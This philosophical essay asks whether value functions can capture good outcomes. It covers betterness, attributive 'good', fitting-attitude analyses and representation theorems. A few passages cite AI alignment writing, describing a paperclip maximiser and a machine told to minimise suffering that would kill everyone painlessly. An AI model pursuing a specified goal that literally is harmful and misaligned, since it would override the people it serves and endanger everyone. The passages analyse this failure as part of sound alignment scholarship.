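# Whether a formal notion of value can capture what people mean by good outcomes

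## What is a value function, and what is it being asked to do?

A value function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Economists use such functions to compare public policies, and moral philosophers use them to state theories of the good precisely. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) took up the idea when they asked what goal a powerful machine should have. All of this work assumes that the relation "better than" has enough structure for numbers to represent it. Whether it does is partly a mathematical question, but ethics and metaethics (the study of what moral judgements are and what, if anything, makes them true) are needed to address whether such a function would also capture what people mean when they call an outcome good.

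### Ranking and numbering outcomes

Suppose a town council has money for one project: a clinic, a flood wall, a library or a fountain. Each choice leads to an outcome, a way things could turn out, and anyone comparing outcomes has to describe them as fully as the evaluation requires. "The town builds a clinic" leaves out too much, because whether that is better than a flood wall depends on who falls ill, who would otherwise go without treatment and whether the river rises. Where only people's wellbeing is at stake, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, takes an outcome to be specific enough to fix everything that matters to the wellbeing of anyone concerned. If the evaluation also counted the birds on the river bank, the description would have to include them. So "clinic" is shorthand for a whole course of events that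 includes building the clinic and what happens afterwards.

Suppose further that the clinic outcome is better than the flood wall, the flood wall better than the library, and the library better than the fountain. These are facts about the betterness relation, which holds between two outcomes when one is better than the other. A ranking is complete if, for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. If the library were neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as the flood wall, the town's ranking would be incomplete. A ranking is transitive if, whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C. The philosopher John Broome (1993), in *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, regards the transitivity of betterness as a fact of logic, on the ground that "more F than" is transitive whatever "F" stands for.

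Numbers can match a ranking only if it is complete and transitive, because of any two numbers one is at least as large as the other, and "larger than" is transitive. Conversely, every complete and transitive ranking of a finite list has a numbering that fits. If each outcome gets one point for every outcome it is at least as good as, including itself, the town's four outcomes receive 4, 3, 2 and 1. With infinitely many outcomes, there can be no numbering that fits. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, points to rankings in which one consideration takes absolute priority over another, some of which have no value function. When a ranking does have a value function, other numberings always fit it too.

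| Outcome | First numbering | Second numbering |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 4 | 100 |
| Flood wall | 3 | 9 |
| Library | 2 | 8 |
| Fountain | 1 | 0 |

Both columns are value functions for the same ranking. A function v represents the betterness relation if, for any outcomes x and y, v(x) > v(y) exactly when x is better than y. Any change to the numbers that preserves their order therefore gives another value function for the same ranking.

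In the first column, the step from library to flood wall is as large as the step from flood wall to clinic. In the second, the step from flood wall to clinic is ninety-one times as large as the step from library to flood wall. If the numbers are ordinal, they show only the order of the outcomes, and this difference between the columns means nothing. If they are cardinal, they also show how much better one outcome is than another, and at most one of the columns can be right. Broome's test is that betterness is cardinal if we can sensibly ask whether A's lead over B is bigger than C's lead over D. Cardinal numbers can still be rescaled. Multiplying every number in the first column by ten and adding five gives 45, 35, 25 and 15, and the steps are still equal. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way. Their zero points and unit sizes are conventions, but the ratio of one temperature difference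 to another is the same on both scales.

The gaps between the numbers start to matter once the council is unsure what will happen. Suppose it can either have the flood wall for certain or apply for a grant that gives an even chance of the clinic or the fountain. If it goes by averages, it will choose the wall using the first column, since 3 is more than 2.5, and the grant using the second, since 50 is more than 9. Both columns rank the outcomes in the same order but lead to opposite choices about the gamble, so a function meant to guide choices under uncertainty has to contain more than a ranking.

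Neither column settles whether any of the four outcomes is *good*. Broome argues that this leaves no gap in a theory of good outcomes, because to call something good is to say that it is better than some standard, often what would otherwise have happened. The fountain is good compared with leaving the money to be stolen and bad compared with the clinic. On this account, someone who knew every such comparison would know everything about the fountain's goodness. Width, by contrast, has an absolute zero, so to say that an electron has no width is to say more than that nothing is narrower.

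The philosopher Derek Parfit resisted this reduction in the case of causing a person to exist. He held that this cannot be better for the person, because if they had never existed there would have been nobody for things to be worse for, but that it may still be *good* for them. Broome replies that by "good" Parfit seems to mean better than an empty life, one with no good or bad things in it. This leaves open whether it is a good thing that such a life is lived, which depends on how a world with that life compares to a world without it.

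### Value functions and utility functions

Now suppose that the mayor most wants the fountain, which will carry the mayor's name, followed by the clinic, the wall and the library. Assigning them 4, 3, 2 and 1 in that order gives a utility function, which is a rule that assigns numbers to outcomes to match an agent's preferences, whether or not what the agent prefers is good. The mathematics is the same as before, and only the relation that the numbers represent has changed. The fountain can therefore have a 4 in the mayor's utility function and a 1 in the value function without contradiction.

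The word "utility" has helped blur this distinction. Broome complains that economists use it in two senses. When they add up people's utilities to judge a policy, they mean how well off people are. In the theory of choice, they define it as the value of a function that represents a person's preferences, so anyone whose preferences have such a function maximises utility, whatever those preferences are. This makes it easy to slide from "she prefers it" to "it is better for her". That step may be sound, since some philosophers hold that a person's good consists in getting what she prefers, but it is a claim about wellbeing and needs an argument. Even with that argument, the mayor's numbers would measure only what is good for the mayor. Broome himself applies utility theory to betterness because betterness seems to satisfy the axioms that economists wrote for preference, which implies nothing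 about whether satisfying preferences is good.

With machines, the gap can be arbitrarily wide. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) describe a system built to maximise the number of paperclips in existence, so its utility function is a count of paperclips. They argue that great skill at reaching this goal gives no reason to expect the system to decide that it has made enough. This is close to Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Terminology doesn't help either. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* lists utility functions, value functions, loss functions and reward functions as equivalent tools for defining the goals of machine learning systems. A "value function" in that sense belongs with the mayor's numbers, because it describes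 what a system is built to pursue.

### From Bentham's sums to the goals of machines

Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) gives an early method for putting numbers on outcomes. It estimates each pleasure and pain that an act will produce by its intensity, duration, certainty and so on, finds the balance for each person affected, and adds up the balances. Bentham did not expect anyone to do all this before every judgement, and, as Greaves remarks, he offered no argument for adding the balances rather than combining them in some other way. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet certain conditions can be treated as maximising the average, or expected, value of a utility function. The economist John Harsanyi used their utilities in the 1950s to defend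 the additive formula, which Broome's *Modern utilitarianism* writes as G = g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + …, where G is the goodness of a state of affairs and each g is one person's wellbeing. Kenneth Arrow had already warned in 1951 that the new utility scale had no special ethical significance, and Broome later restated Harsanyi's theorem in terms of betterness instead of preference. The mathematician Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) warned that people who start a machine too fast for them to interrupt need to be certain that they have given it the goal they actually want, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed a way to find such a goal, and Muehlhauser and Helm surveyed the reasons why it is hard to state. Eckersley used impossibility theorems from ethics to argue that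 an artificial general intelligence should not have a utility function at all.

### Three claims about capturing value

"Capturing value" can mean at least three things. A choice theorist may only need to know that a suitable function exists, an engineer needs a function they can use, and a philosopher may want to know whether the function explains anything. An argument that value can be captured in one sense is easily mistaken for an argument that it can be captured in another.

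*Representation* is the claim that there exists a function that orders outcomes exactly as they are better or worse. The function need not be simple or have a formula that anyone could write, because in mathematics a function is any pairing of each input with one output. In *Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky makes this point against people who look for a single supreme goal from which all of ethics would follow. He argues that a utility function can have any number of terms, and that human values probably need a great many. The complexity of what people care about is therefore no evidence against representation, though an incomplete or intransitive betterness relation would be.

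*Specification* is the claim that people can write the function down, or define a procedure that yields it. Bentham's sum is an attempt at a formula. Yudkowsky proposes a procedure that starts from facts about people's minds and works out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Nobody would then have to list what is valuable, because the procedure would produce the list. The motive for this is clear in a simple case where Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, believing the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving him box A respects his decision but doesn't help him, and with better information he would have asked for box B.

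It is easy to define a procedure but hard to define the right one. Yudkowsky concedes that one could attach the label to a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves. Muehlhauser and Helm make a similar point about formulas by imagining an all-powerful genie that enforces, to the letter, whatever moral theory it is given. Told to maximise pleasure, the genie fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating one blissful experience. They add that a machine with the final goal of minimising human suffering would probably find a painless way to kill everyone. A committed hedonist could accept the first result as the best possible outcome. Readers who object to both results have grounds to reject the two formulas, but not yet to doubt that a value function can represent betterness. When they judge those outcomes worse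 than others, they rely on a betterness relation that the formulas failed to match.

One could also trivially define the function as whichever one gives higher numbers to better outcomes. This definition is correct but useless, because nobody can apply it without already knowing which outcomes are better.

*Grounding* is the claim that the function's output is what makes judgements of goodness true. In a football league, the points total makes a team the champion, so the total can't be wrong about who won. A pundit's ranking of the strongest teams may be accurate, but the teams on it are strong because of how they play. A value function, as usually defined, is like the pundit's ranking. Broome treats betterness as the underlying relation, generally more fundamental than value, and the function as a way of representing it. Most philosophers also think that something other than the function's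 output makes things good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, they agree almost universally that a thing has whatever value it has because of features that are not themselves evaluative, as an experience may be good because it is pleasant.

Representation can hold without either of the stronger claims. A government that may fund any combination of forty projects has about 1.1 trillion combinations to choose from, each with its own outcome. If betterness is complete and transitive over those outcomes, a value function for them exists, by the same point-counting rule used for the town. But nobody has written that function down or knows enough of the comparisons to apply the rule, so there is representation without specification. With the town's four outcomes, specification is easy, and the table above achieves it. Yet the clinic is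 better because of the people it treats, not because it has a 4 beside it, and it would still be better if the table were lost. The second column, which gives the clinic 100, raises another problem for grounding. If a number made the clinic best, it would be hard to say whether that number was the 4 or the 100.

Both of the stronger claims imply representation, the claim that some function orders outcomes correctly. A correct specification gives us such a function, and a function whose output determines which outcomes are better also orders them correctly. Neither of the stronger claims implies the other, since the function that determines which outcomes are better might be one that nobody could ever write down.

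Anyone who takes grounding seriously therefore has to say what, other than the numbers, makes one outcome better than another. A hedonist can say that an outcome is better because it contains more pleasure, and that the numbers only measure the pleasure. Someone who identifies the good with what people would want under ideal conditions can say that an outcome is better because people would prefer it under those conditions. Yudkowsky's essay proposes extrapolated volition as a target for a machine, which does not commit anyone to this second view. Those who do hold it must accept that if the idealisation were carried out correctly and ranked the fountain above the clinic, the fountain would be the better outcome, and a resident who still disagreed would be mistaken.

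## Is there such a thing as a good outcome?

In making its ranking, the council assumed that one whole course of events can be better than another. Several philosophers deny this, or deny that calling a course of events better means anything until the speaker specifies what kind of thing it is a better example of, or whom it is better for. If they are right, there is no relation for a value function's numbers to represent, so the function fails before questions of completeness or arithmetic arise.

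### Good cars, good melons and good events

Peter Geach's *Good and Evil* (1956) distinguishes predicative adjectives, such as "red", from attributive ones, such as "good", by testing whether the adjective can apply separately from the noun. A red car is a car and is red, and two people could establish these facts separately. One might see the colour from a distance, while a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that the thing is a car. Nobody could identify a good car by combining one report that it is good with another that it is a car. "Big" is also attributive. If "a big flea" meant something that is a flea and is big, a big flea would be a big animal.

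Peter Geach argued that the standard for "good" depends on the noun it describes, but that this doesn't make the word hopelessly ambiguous. He compared it with "the square of". You can't square every number by multiplying it by the same number, yet each number has a definite square. Likewise, no single description fits both good knives and good stomachs, but anyone who knows what a knife is for can work out what a good one is like.

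"Outcome" is a poor candidate for a word that supplies a standard of goodness. Geach thought "event" was too empty a word to supply one. His example was the murder of Caesar. Dying that way is bad for any living creature, but it suited a man who hoped that people would worship him as a god, and it was a good or bad act by his killers. Geach held that it was senseless to ask whether the murder was a good or bad *event*. An outcome, meaning a whole way that things could turn out, seems to supply no standard either, because it has no purpose in the way that a knife is for cutting.

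*Goodness* (Turp, 2016) retells a story that Judith Jarvis Thomson used to make a similar point. A grocer points to a melon and says it's good. Asked whether he means it's a good melon, he says he has no idea about that and meant only that it's a good thing. Thomson was arguing against G. E. Moore, whose *Principia Ethica* (1903) made goodness the starting point of ethics and explained right action as the action with the best results. In her view, there is no such property as goodness, and things are good only in some way, such as good as toasters, good at chess or good for your diet. Richard Kraut also rejects absolute goodness, the goodness a thing would have without being good for anyone or good of its kind.

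The council can still rank the options by how good they are for particular people. The clinic is better for the sick, the wall for people who live by the river, and the fountain for the mayor, and a function could represent each of these rankings. But the council has no ranking of outcomes as simply better, rather than better for someone. It could merge the separate rankings by some rule, but claiming that the top option is better, and not just selected by the rule, seems to bring back the notion that Kraut rejects.

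### Foot on benevolence

Philippa Foot's objection is narrower. According to Scheffler (1985), she questioned whether one state of affairs can be better than another in the way that consequentialists need when they claim that one ought always to do whatever has the best outcome. She accepted that "better" has a clear use within benevolence, since a benevolent person aims at the good of others and so wants some things to happen rather than others. She found no clear use for it beyond that. In *The Grammar of Goodness*, an interview with Voorhoeve (2009), she recalled that she couldn't get her "feet on the ground" with notions like the best state of affairs, whereas virtues and vices made sense to her.

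The restriction matters when benevolence conflicts with justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* describes two of her cases, each about someone driving along a shore as the tide comes in. In the first, the driver can reach either one stranded person or five others. In the second, the driver can reach the five only by running somebody over. Foot held that the driver may save the five in the first case but not in the second. A consequentialist will say that one death is a better outcome than five in both cases, and will find it strange that morality should forbid the better outcome. Foot answered that "better outcome" has no authority independent of the virtues. A person who limits their charity only where justice requires it does not lack charity, so the driver who refuses to kill does not lack any desire that a good person would have.

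One can agree with Foot about the driver and still keep the ranking. In *Value Theory*, Hurka separates judging actions, which belongs to the theory of the right, from judging states of affairs, which belongs to the theory of value. Killing one person to save five can then be wrong even though the outcome would be better. Hurka also points out that people evaluate things nobody chose, such as the pain that follows an unforeseeable accident. Foot could reply that a benevolent person would wish the accident had not happened. But then benevolence covers nearly everything the council has to compare, and her objection applies only to outcomes that somebody could reach by wronging someone else.

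### Does "better" need a noun?

Geach's test shows less than he thought. *The Concept of Intrinsic Goodness* (Tucker 2017) discusses an example that Thomson herself came to accept. A famous philosopher need not be famous, since sometimes only other philosophers have heard of them. But Barack Obama is famous, not just famous for a politician. The same adjective can depend on a noun in one sentence and stand alone in another, and perhaps "good" can too.

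Thomson replied that we know what it is to be simply famous, namely to be well known, but nobody has explained what it is to be simply good. Tucker objects that the grammar was supposed to show that there is no such property, whereas Thomson's reply uses the lack of a property to settle the grammar. Moore thought intrinsic goodness could not be defined and described it through principles instead, such as that a thing which has it would still have it if nothing else existed. That is a reasonable way to introduce a basic term, but it won't help anyone who says they cannot grasp the term at all.

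Thomson and Tucker agree that there can be no useful property shared by everything that is good in any way at all. Something that was good in no way would be a good counterexample to the claim that everything is good in some way, so it would be good in some way after all. Since everything would have this property, nobody could use it to rank outcomes. Tucker defends Moore by arguing that Moore never relied on such a property.

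Turp accepts that "good" usually needs a noun, but thinks that even after we call something a good human life, we can still ask whether it is worth pursuing. Tolstoy, at the height of his success, with money and a loving family, kept asking himself "Why? Well, and then?" His life was going well by the ordinary standards for a human life, but he doubted whether such a life was worth pursuing. Turp argues that it does not help to answer that a good human life serves our interests, because the fact that we have those interests is one more fact about our nature, and we can ask whether it is good that they are satisfied. For example, a broiler chicken's body may be well organised for ends that nobody in its position would endorse.

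The example shows that people ask questions that Geach's account cannot accommodate, though not that those questions have answers. The council's question seems to be one of them, because a member who wonders whether the future with the clinic is better than the future with the wall is not wondering which is the better example of a future.

Broome sees no mystery in betterness, which he calls a "mundane matter". We say that sun is generally better than rain, wonder whether it would be better to change jobs, and argue about the best way of coping with the sufferings of refugees. Geach could find a noun for each of these (better weather, a better job, a better policy), so the examples do not refute him. But comparatives often depend less on a noun than the adjectives they come from do. Nothing is simply big, yet a small elephant is bigger than a big flea. The parallel is imperfect, because fleas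 and elephants share one scale of size, whereas it makes little sense to ask whether a good knife is better than a good melon. But a value function only has to compare outcomes with other outcomes.

Rønnow-Rasmussen (2023), in *Detaching Betterness From Value*, agrees with Geach that facts and states of affairs are too thin to supply a standard, but draws the opposite conclusion. Since people sensibly call some facts better than others, there must be uses of "good" and "better" that don't need a standard drawn from the noun. This seems the more natural reading of the evidence, because people who argue about refugees understand one another without a theory of what kind of thing an outcome is.

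### Saying everything with "better"

Broome's larger claim, that there is nothing more to goodness than betterness, would let a defender of value functions do without the word "good". He calls a property reducible to its comparative if every statement about the property means the same as some statement that uses only the comparative. For example, "The Mississippi is wide" means that the Mississippi is wider than a typical river. Width is still not reducible, because "An electron has no width" cannot be restated using only "wider than".

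The reduction fails wherever a property has an absolute degree that comparisons alone do not fix. Correctness has a maximum, so a calculation can be perfectly correct, which means more than being at least as correct as any other. Attractiveness has a zero, and it is the closest model for what absolute goodness would be like. Attractive things lie on one side of a point, perhaps a vague one, where things neither attract nor repel, and repellent things lie on the other. You could know that pandas are more attractive than toads and less attractive than kittens without knowing which side of that point they are on, and so without knowing whether they are attractive. Broome therefore tests for absolute goodness by looking for a similar point on the scale from worst to best.

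There is often a line between good and bad, but it comes from comparing something with what Broome calls the obvious standard. When someone says "It is a good thing you remembered the corkscrew", the standard is the evening on which you forgot it. For a proposition, the standard is its negation, and the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey formalized this so that zero always falls between the goodness of a proposition and the goodness of its negation. For a life, the comparison may be between going on living and dying now, or between a world in which someone lives that life and a world in which nobody does. Knowing how every world compares with every other would settle the second comparison, but knowing the same about lives would not.

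The empty life, which Broome took Parfit to have in mind, is harder to explain by comparisons alone. We can use comparisons to identify what such a life lacks, since pleasure is a good thing in life if a life with more of it is better, other things being equal. But "no pleasure and no pain" is a natural zero, like the electron's, and doesn't depend on any comparison. If a good life just means one that is better than an empty life, goodness has an absolute zero and can't be reduced to comparisons.

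Broome replies with a version of Moore's open-question argument. We can intelligibly ask whether it would have been better if someone who was unconscious from birth to death had never lived, and some people will answer yes. If they are right, it is bad that this empty life was lived, and "empty" cannot simply *mean* "neither good nor bad". He therefore holds that wellbeing, which consists of the good and bad things in a life, has a natural zero and that goodness does not.

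Broome thinks philosophers have wasted effort by looking for more than comparisons. Thomas Nagel asked whether it is terrible to die at 82. Broome thinks there is almost nothing to say except that it is better than dying at 81 and worse than dying at 84, and the only remaining question is which comparison the speaker has in mind. Not everyone accepts this reduction of "good" to "better". Rønnow-Rasmussen cites an exchange in which Erik Carlson defends an analysis of "good" in terms of "better" and Johan Gustafsson rejects analyses in either direction.

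If Broome is right, choosing the zero of a value function means choosing a standard of comparison. Suppose the steps in the town's first numbering are meaningful, and the outcome in which someone steals the money gets 0. All four projects are good compared with the theft. If the council would otherwise have built the library, we can make the library the zero instead by subtracting 2 from every number.

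| Outcome | Zero at the theft | Zero at the library |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 4 | 2 |
| Flood wall | 3 | 1 |
| Library | 2 | 0 |
| Fountain | 1 | −1 |

The fountain has gone from good to bad, although nothing in the town has changed and every choice stays the same. The wall still beats an even chance of clinic or fountain, now by 1 to 0.5 instead of 3 to 2.5. Statements about ratios, however, no longer hold. The clinic looked twice as good as the library on the old scale, but that comparison means nothing on the new one. A minus sign in front of an outcome's number therefore means only that the outcome is worse than the chosen standard.

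### Better without being good

On Broome's account, betterness implies goodness in one sense, since anything better than the obvious standard is good by that standard. Rønnow-Rasmussen doubts that betterness must involve any value at all. In one of his cases, someone adds a yellow spot to a blank canvas and judges that the canvas is now better. He sees nothing in the logic of "better" that forces them to think that the spotted canvas is good or that the blank one was bad. In another case, a man has no opinion about where his armchair stands. His partner moves it, and he says "This is better" because he can now reach the lamp without getting up. The man need not believe that reaching lamps from armchairs is good.

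A natural reply is that the chair's new position is good as a means. Rønnow-Rasmussen answers that "instrumental value" may not name a kind of value, just as quicksilver isn't a kind of silver. Calling the position a means to reaching the lamp describes what it makes possible, which one can do without evaluating it. This isn't fully convincing, because if reaching the lamp had no value even for the man in the chair, it is hard to see why he would say "better" and not merely "different". Rønnow-Rasmussen deliberately sets aside goodness *for someone*, but that is the obvious explanation here. The canvas example is stronger. Rønnow-Rasmussen claims only that people who talk this way make sense, not that he has settled the matter.

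The canvas example poses some difficulty for Broome. The canvas would otherwise have been blank, so on his account the spotted one ought to count as good. He can accept this in the modest sense in which it was a good thing that you remembered the corkscrew. Anyone who still refuses to call the canvas good must be using "good" in another sense, and Broome would say they need to explain that sense.

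The value function can be used whichever side of this dispute is right, because v(x) is greater than v(y) whenever x is better than y, whether or not either has any value of its own. But if Rønnow-Rasmussen is right, the function does not measure a quantity of goodness that an outcome contains.

### Fitting to prefer

If "better" does not refer to a larger quantity of something, it could instead be defined in terms of preference. On a fitting-attitude analysis, x is better than y if it is fitting to prefer x to y. Other evaluative words are defined in the same way, so that a thing is admirable if it is fitting to admire it, and good if it is fitting to favour it. Some versions refer to what there is *reason* to prefer. Rønnow-Rasmussen finds the analysis appealing because preference is already comparative. He can prefer burning his thumb to burning his whole hand without believing that a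 burnt thumb is good. The analysis also offers a reply to Thomson, because friendship and pleasure can both be good without sharing some elusive quality, so long as it is fitting to favour both.

According to Hurka, the dispute with Moore's followers is smaller than it looks. People who think goodness can't be analysed usually agree that the good is what it is correct to love and what we have reason to desire. They disagree about which of these claims explains the other.

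The analysis may, however, matter for the zero of a value function. Rønnow-Rasmussen describes Wlodek Rabinowicz's view, on which a thing is strictly neutral if we ought to be indifferent to it, and weakly neutral if we may favour it, disfavour it or be indifferent. Rønnow-Rasmussen takes indifference to be an attitude independent of a person's preferences. If so, an outcome could merit indifference whatever its alternatives, which would be an absolute zero of the kind Broome looked for and did not find. Broome could answer that favouring an outcome is simply preferring it to some alternative, usually its not happening.

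On this analysis, a value function is also a utility function for an agent who has exactly the preferences it is fitting to have. The mayor's numbers are not a value function, because having one's name on a fountain does not make it fitting to prefer the fountain to the clinic.

A well-known objection to defining "better" as what people have reason to prefer involves a demon who threatens to punish people terribly unless they admire him. They have an excellent reason to admire him, but he is not admirable. Suppose the demon will likewise torment the council members unless they come to prefer the fountain to the clinic. He can read their minds, and he doesn't care what they build. They now have an excellent reason to prefer the fountain, but the clinic is still better. Philosophers call the threat a reason of the wrong kind, but it is hard to say what the right kind is. If the right reasons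 are the ones that bear on whether the clinic is better, the definition is circular.

One proposal is that the right reasons for an attitude come from features of the thing itself, and the wrong ones from the benefits of having the attitude. But the demon's disposition to punish people who don't admire him is one of his features, so this proposal doesn't rule it out as a right reason. Another proposal is that the threat gives people no reason to admire the demon, only a reason to *want* to admire him or to take a pill that would make them admire him. This is somewhat plausible because people can't admire at will, but anyone who thinks a bad enough threat can be a reason for any attitude will see it as special pleading.

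Many defenders appeal to the word "fitting" and point to other cases in which what is fitting differs from what there is reason to feel. A joke told at a funeral can be funny, so that amusement fits it, even though there is every reason not to be amused. Similarly, the demon is a fitting object of fear but not of admiration. This gives the right answer about the demon, but it leaves fittingness as unexplained as Moore left goodness, and someone who doesn't understand "a better outcome" may not understand "an outcome that it is fitting to prefer" either. The analysis still ties betterness to preference without counting every reason for a preference. On this analysis, a council member who gives in to the demon has acted sensibly but now prefers the worse outcome.

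## When can numbers represent a ranking of outcomes?

A value function exists only if the ranking of outcomes has the right structure, whatever makes one outcome better than another. The rule used for the town's four projects, which gives an outcome one point for each outcome it is at least as good as, can fail when there are infinitely many outcomes. Two outcomes may each be at least as good as infinitely many others, so both score infinity even if one is better.

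### From points to markers

A change in the scoring fixes this if the outcomes are countable, meaning that they can be numbered first, second, third and so on without leaving any out. List the outcomes in any order, and give the first a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. The weights never add up to more than 1, so every score is finite. Each outcome's score is the total weight of the outcomes it is better than, plus half the weight of those it equals, including itself. If x is better than y, then x is also better than everything that y beats or equals, so x scores more. *Ordinal measurement* gives the general result that a ranking of countably many items has a utility function exactly when it is complete and transitive.

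Some sets are uncountable, meaning that no list can include all their members. Georg Cantor proved this of the real numbers between 0 and 1. If a flood can reach any height, then outcomes that differ only in the height of the flood are uncountable too. The scoring still works if there is a countable set of outcomes, the markers, such that whenever x is better than y, some marker is at least as good as y and no better than x. Mathematicians call such a set a countable order-dense subset. For floods, the heights that are exact fractions of a metre will do, since there is a fraction between any two heights. Each outcome scores the full weight of the markers it is better than and half the weight of those it is exactly as good as. When x is better than y, the marker between them ensures that x scores higher.

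The markers are also necessary. Given a value function, we can pick one outcome whose number lies between each pair of fractions, if there is one. Where the function jumps between two numbers with no outcome in between, we add an outcome from each side of the jump. There are only countably many pairs of fractions, and only countably many jumps, because each jump contains a fraction of its own, so the chosen outcomes are a countable set of markers. A ranking therefore has an ordinal value function if and only if it is complete and transitive and has a countable order-dense subset. This result goes back to the mathematician Garrett Birkhoff and the economist Gerard Debreu.

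### A ranking that no numbers fit

Suppose a council measures safety and comfort by real numbers from 0 to 1 and gives safety absolute priority, so that comfort only breaks ties. An outcome with safety 0.3 and comfort 0.1 is then better than (0.2, 0.9), which is better than (0.2, 0.8). Such rankings are called lexicographic because dictionaries order words in the same way. This ranking is complete and transitive, but Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) prove in *Models in Microeconomic Theory* that no real-valued function represents it, and they trace the proof to Debreu.

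Suppose some function v represented a ranking that compares outcomes by safety first and by comfort only when safety is equal, with each measured by a real number from 0 to 1. At each level of safety s, full comfort is better than none, so there is a gap between v(s, 0) and the larger number v(s, 1). If s is safer than t, even the least comfortable outcome at s is better than the most comfortable one at t, so v(s, 0) is greater than v(t, 1), and the gaps for s and t do not overlap. Every gap contains a fraction, so choosing one from each gap would give every real number between 0 and 1 a different fraction. But the fractions are countable and the real numbers between 0 and 1 are not, so v cannot exist.

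Numbers cannot represent this ranking because it would need too many markers. Only an outcome with safety s can lie between (s, 1) and (s, 0), so each of the uncountably many safety levels would need its own marker.

Numbers can represent a ranking that gives one consideration absolute priority over another when the possibilities are finite. Osborne and Rubinstein imagine a filmgoer choosing among 2,000 cinema seats, in 40 rows of 50, who wants above all to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far left as possible. If r is the row, counted from the screen, and c is the column, counted from the left, the formula 50r − c + 1 represents these preferences. Moving back one row adds 50, while changing columns adds or subtracts at most 49. The council could likewise put safety first by measuring safety and comfort in whole hundredths and giving each outcome a value of 101 times its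 safety plus its comfort.

Some serious moral views have this lexicographic form. Leximin, for example, ranks one outcome above another if the worst-off person is better off in it. If the worst-off are equally well off in both, the comparison moves to the second-worst-off, and so on. Broome notes that leximin has no value function, though philosophers have taken it seriously as an account of why equality matters. With two people, each outcome can be written as a pair of wellbeing levels, with the lower one first, and the proof above applies with little change.

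Although a single number cannot represent the council's ranking, a pair of numbers can. Each outcome gets the pair (safety, comfort), and the council compares the pairs in dictionary order. The economist John Chipman showed that every complete and transitive ranking can be represented this way, if the lists of numbers can be as long as necessary. Someone who believes in absolute priorities could reasonably call this a value function whose output is a list. It lacks the rate of exchange that a single number seems to provide, but a believer in absolute priorities doesn't think there is such a rate. If the world contains only finitely many outcomes, a single number is also enough, so whether leximin has a single-number value function may depend on whether physics allows infinitely many outcomes.

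### Ranking gambles as well as outcomes

The council's choice between a certain flood wall and an even chance of the clinic or the fountain depended on the gaps between the numbers, and nothing in an ordinal ranking fixes those gaps. Von Neumann and Morgenstern fixed them by ranking gambles along with outcomes. A gamble here is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as a gamble with a probability of 1. In Osborne and Rubinstein's version, the ranking of gambles has to be complete and transitive and satisfy two more conditions:

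- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, there is some probability p, greater than 0 and less than 1, for which B is exactly as good as a chance p of A and otherwise C.
- **Independence.** If one possible outcome of a gamble is replaced by a second gamble, the whole becomes better, worse or neither according to whether the second gamble is better than, worse than or exactly as good as the outcome it replaced.

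The theorem is that if a ranking of gambles over a finite set of outcomes meets these conditions, some function v assigns each outcome a number so that one gamble is at least as good as another exactly when its expected value is at least as high. A gamble's expected value is the sum of p(z)v(z) over all outcomes z, where p(z) is the probability it gives to outcome z.

The proof assigns 1 to the best outcome, here the clinic, and 0 to the worst, the fountain. By continuity, every outcome in between is exactly as good as a gamble with some chance of the clinic and the remaining chance of the fountain. The outcome's number is the chance of the clinic in that gamble. If the flood wall is exactly as good as a 0.7 chance of the clinic and a 0.3 chance of the fountain, and the library is exactly as good as a 0.4 chance of the clinic and a 0.6 chance of the fountain, then the wall gets 0.7 and the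 library gets 0.4.

Suppose the council compares the wall with an even chance of the clinic or the library. By independence, it can replace the library with its equivalent, a 0.4 chance of the clinic and a 0.6 chance of the fountain. The total chance of the clinic is then 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.7, so the gamble is exactly as good as the wall. Every gamble reduces in this way to some chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. That chance is the expected value of v, and the gamble with the higher chance is better.

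Starting from 0 and 1 was a convention. Osborne and Rubinstein note that if v works, so does av + b for any positive a and any b, and that no other function does. The second column below multiplies each number in the first by 100 and adds 50, and the third squares each number in the first.

| | v | 100v + 50 | v² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 1 | 150 | 1 |
| Flood wall | 0.7 | 120 | 0.49 |
| Library | 0.4 | 90 | 0.16 |
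| Fountain | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Average for a 0.7 chance of clinic, otherwise fountain | 0.7 | 120 | 0.7 |

In the first two columns, the gamble's average equals the wall's number, as it should. In the third, the average of the squares is too high and would wrongly favour the gamble. The first two columns also agree about ratios of differences. In both, the step from library to wall is three quarters of the step from fountain to library (0.3/0.4 = 30/40). The zero and the ratios of the numbers themselves differ between the columns and are conventions.

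### Does betterness obey the axioms?

In *The Coherence of Good* (1991), a chapter of his book *Weighing Goods*, Broome argues that betterness satisfies the axioms, both for one person and overall. In *Ethics out of Economics* (1999), he shows how far betterness and preference can still differ.

Broome's example is a valley whose river will soon break its dikes. The flood will ruin the farmers on one side, and those on the other will grow rich without the competition. Engineering works could prevent the flood and keep everybody modestly prosperous, but they would require a tax. Every farmer is confident that the river will flood the other side, so they all prefer not to build the works. Broome asks readers to adjust the details until they are sure that the works are better. The farmers then unanimously prefer the worse option, though none of them need be irrational or badly informed.

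The theorem takes probabilities for granted, but Broome stipulates that there is no objectively correct probability of the river going one way or the other. This doesn't matter in his example, because half the farmers lose everything whichever way the river goes. In other cases the probabilities will affect which gamble is better, so anyone defending a value function for gambles has to say whose probabilities count.

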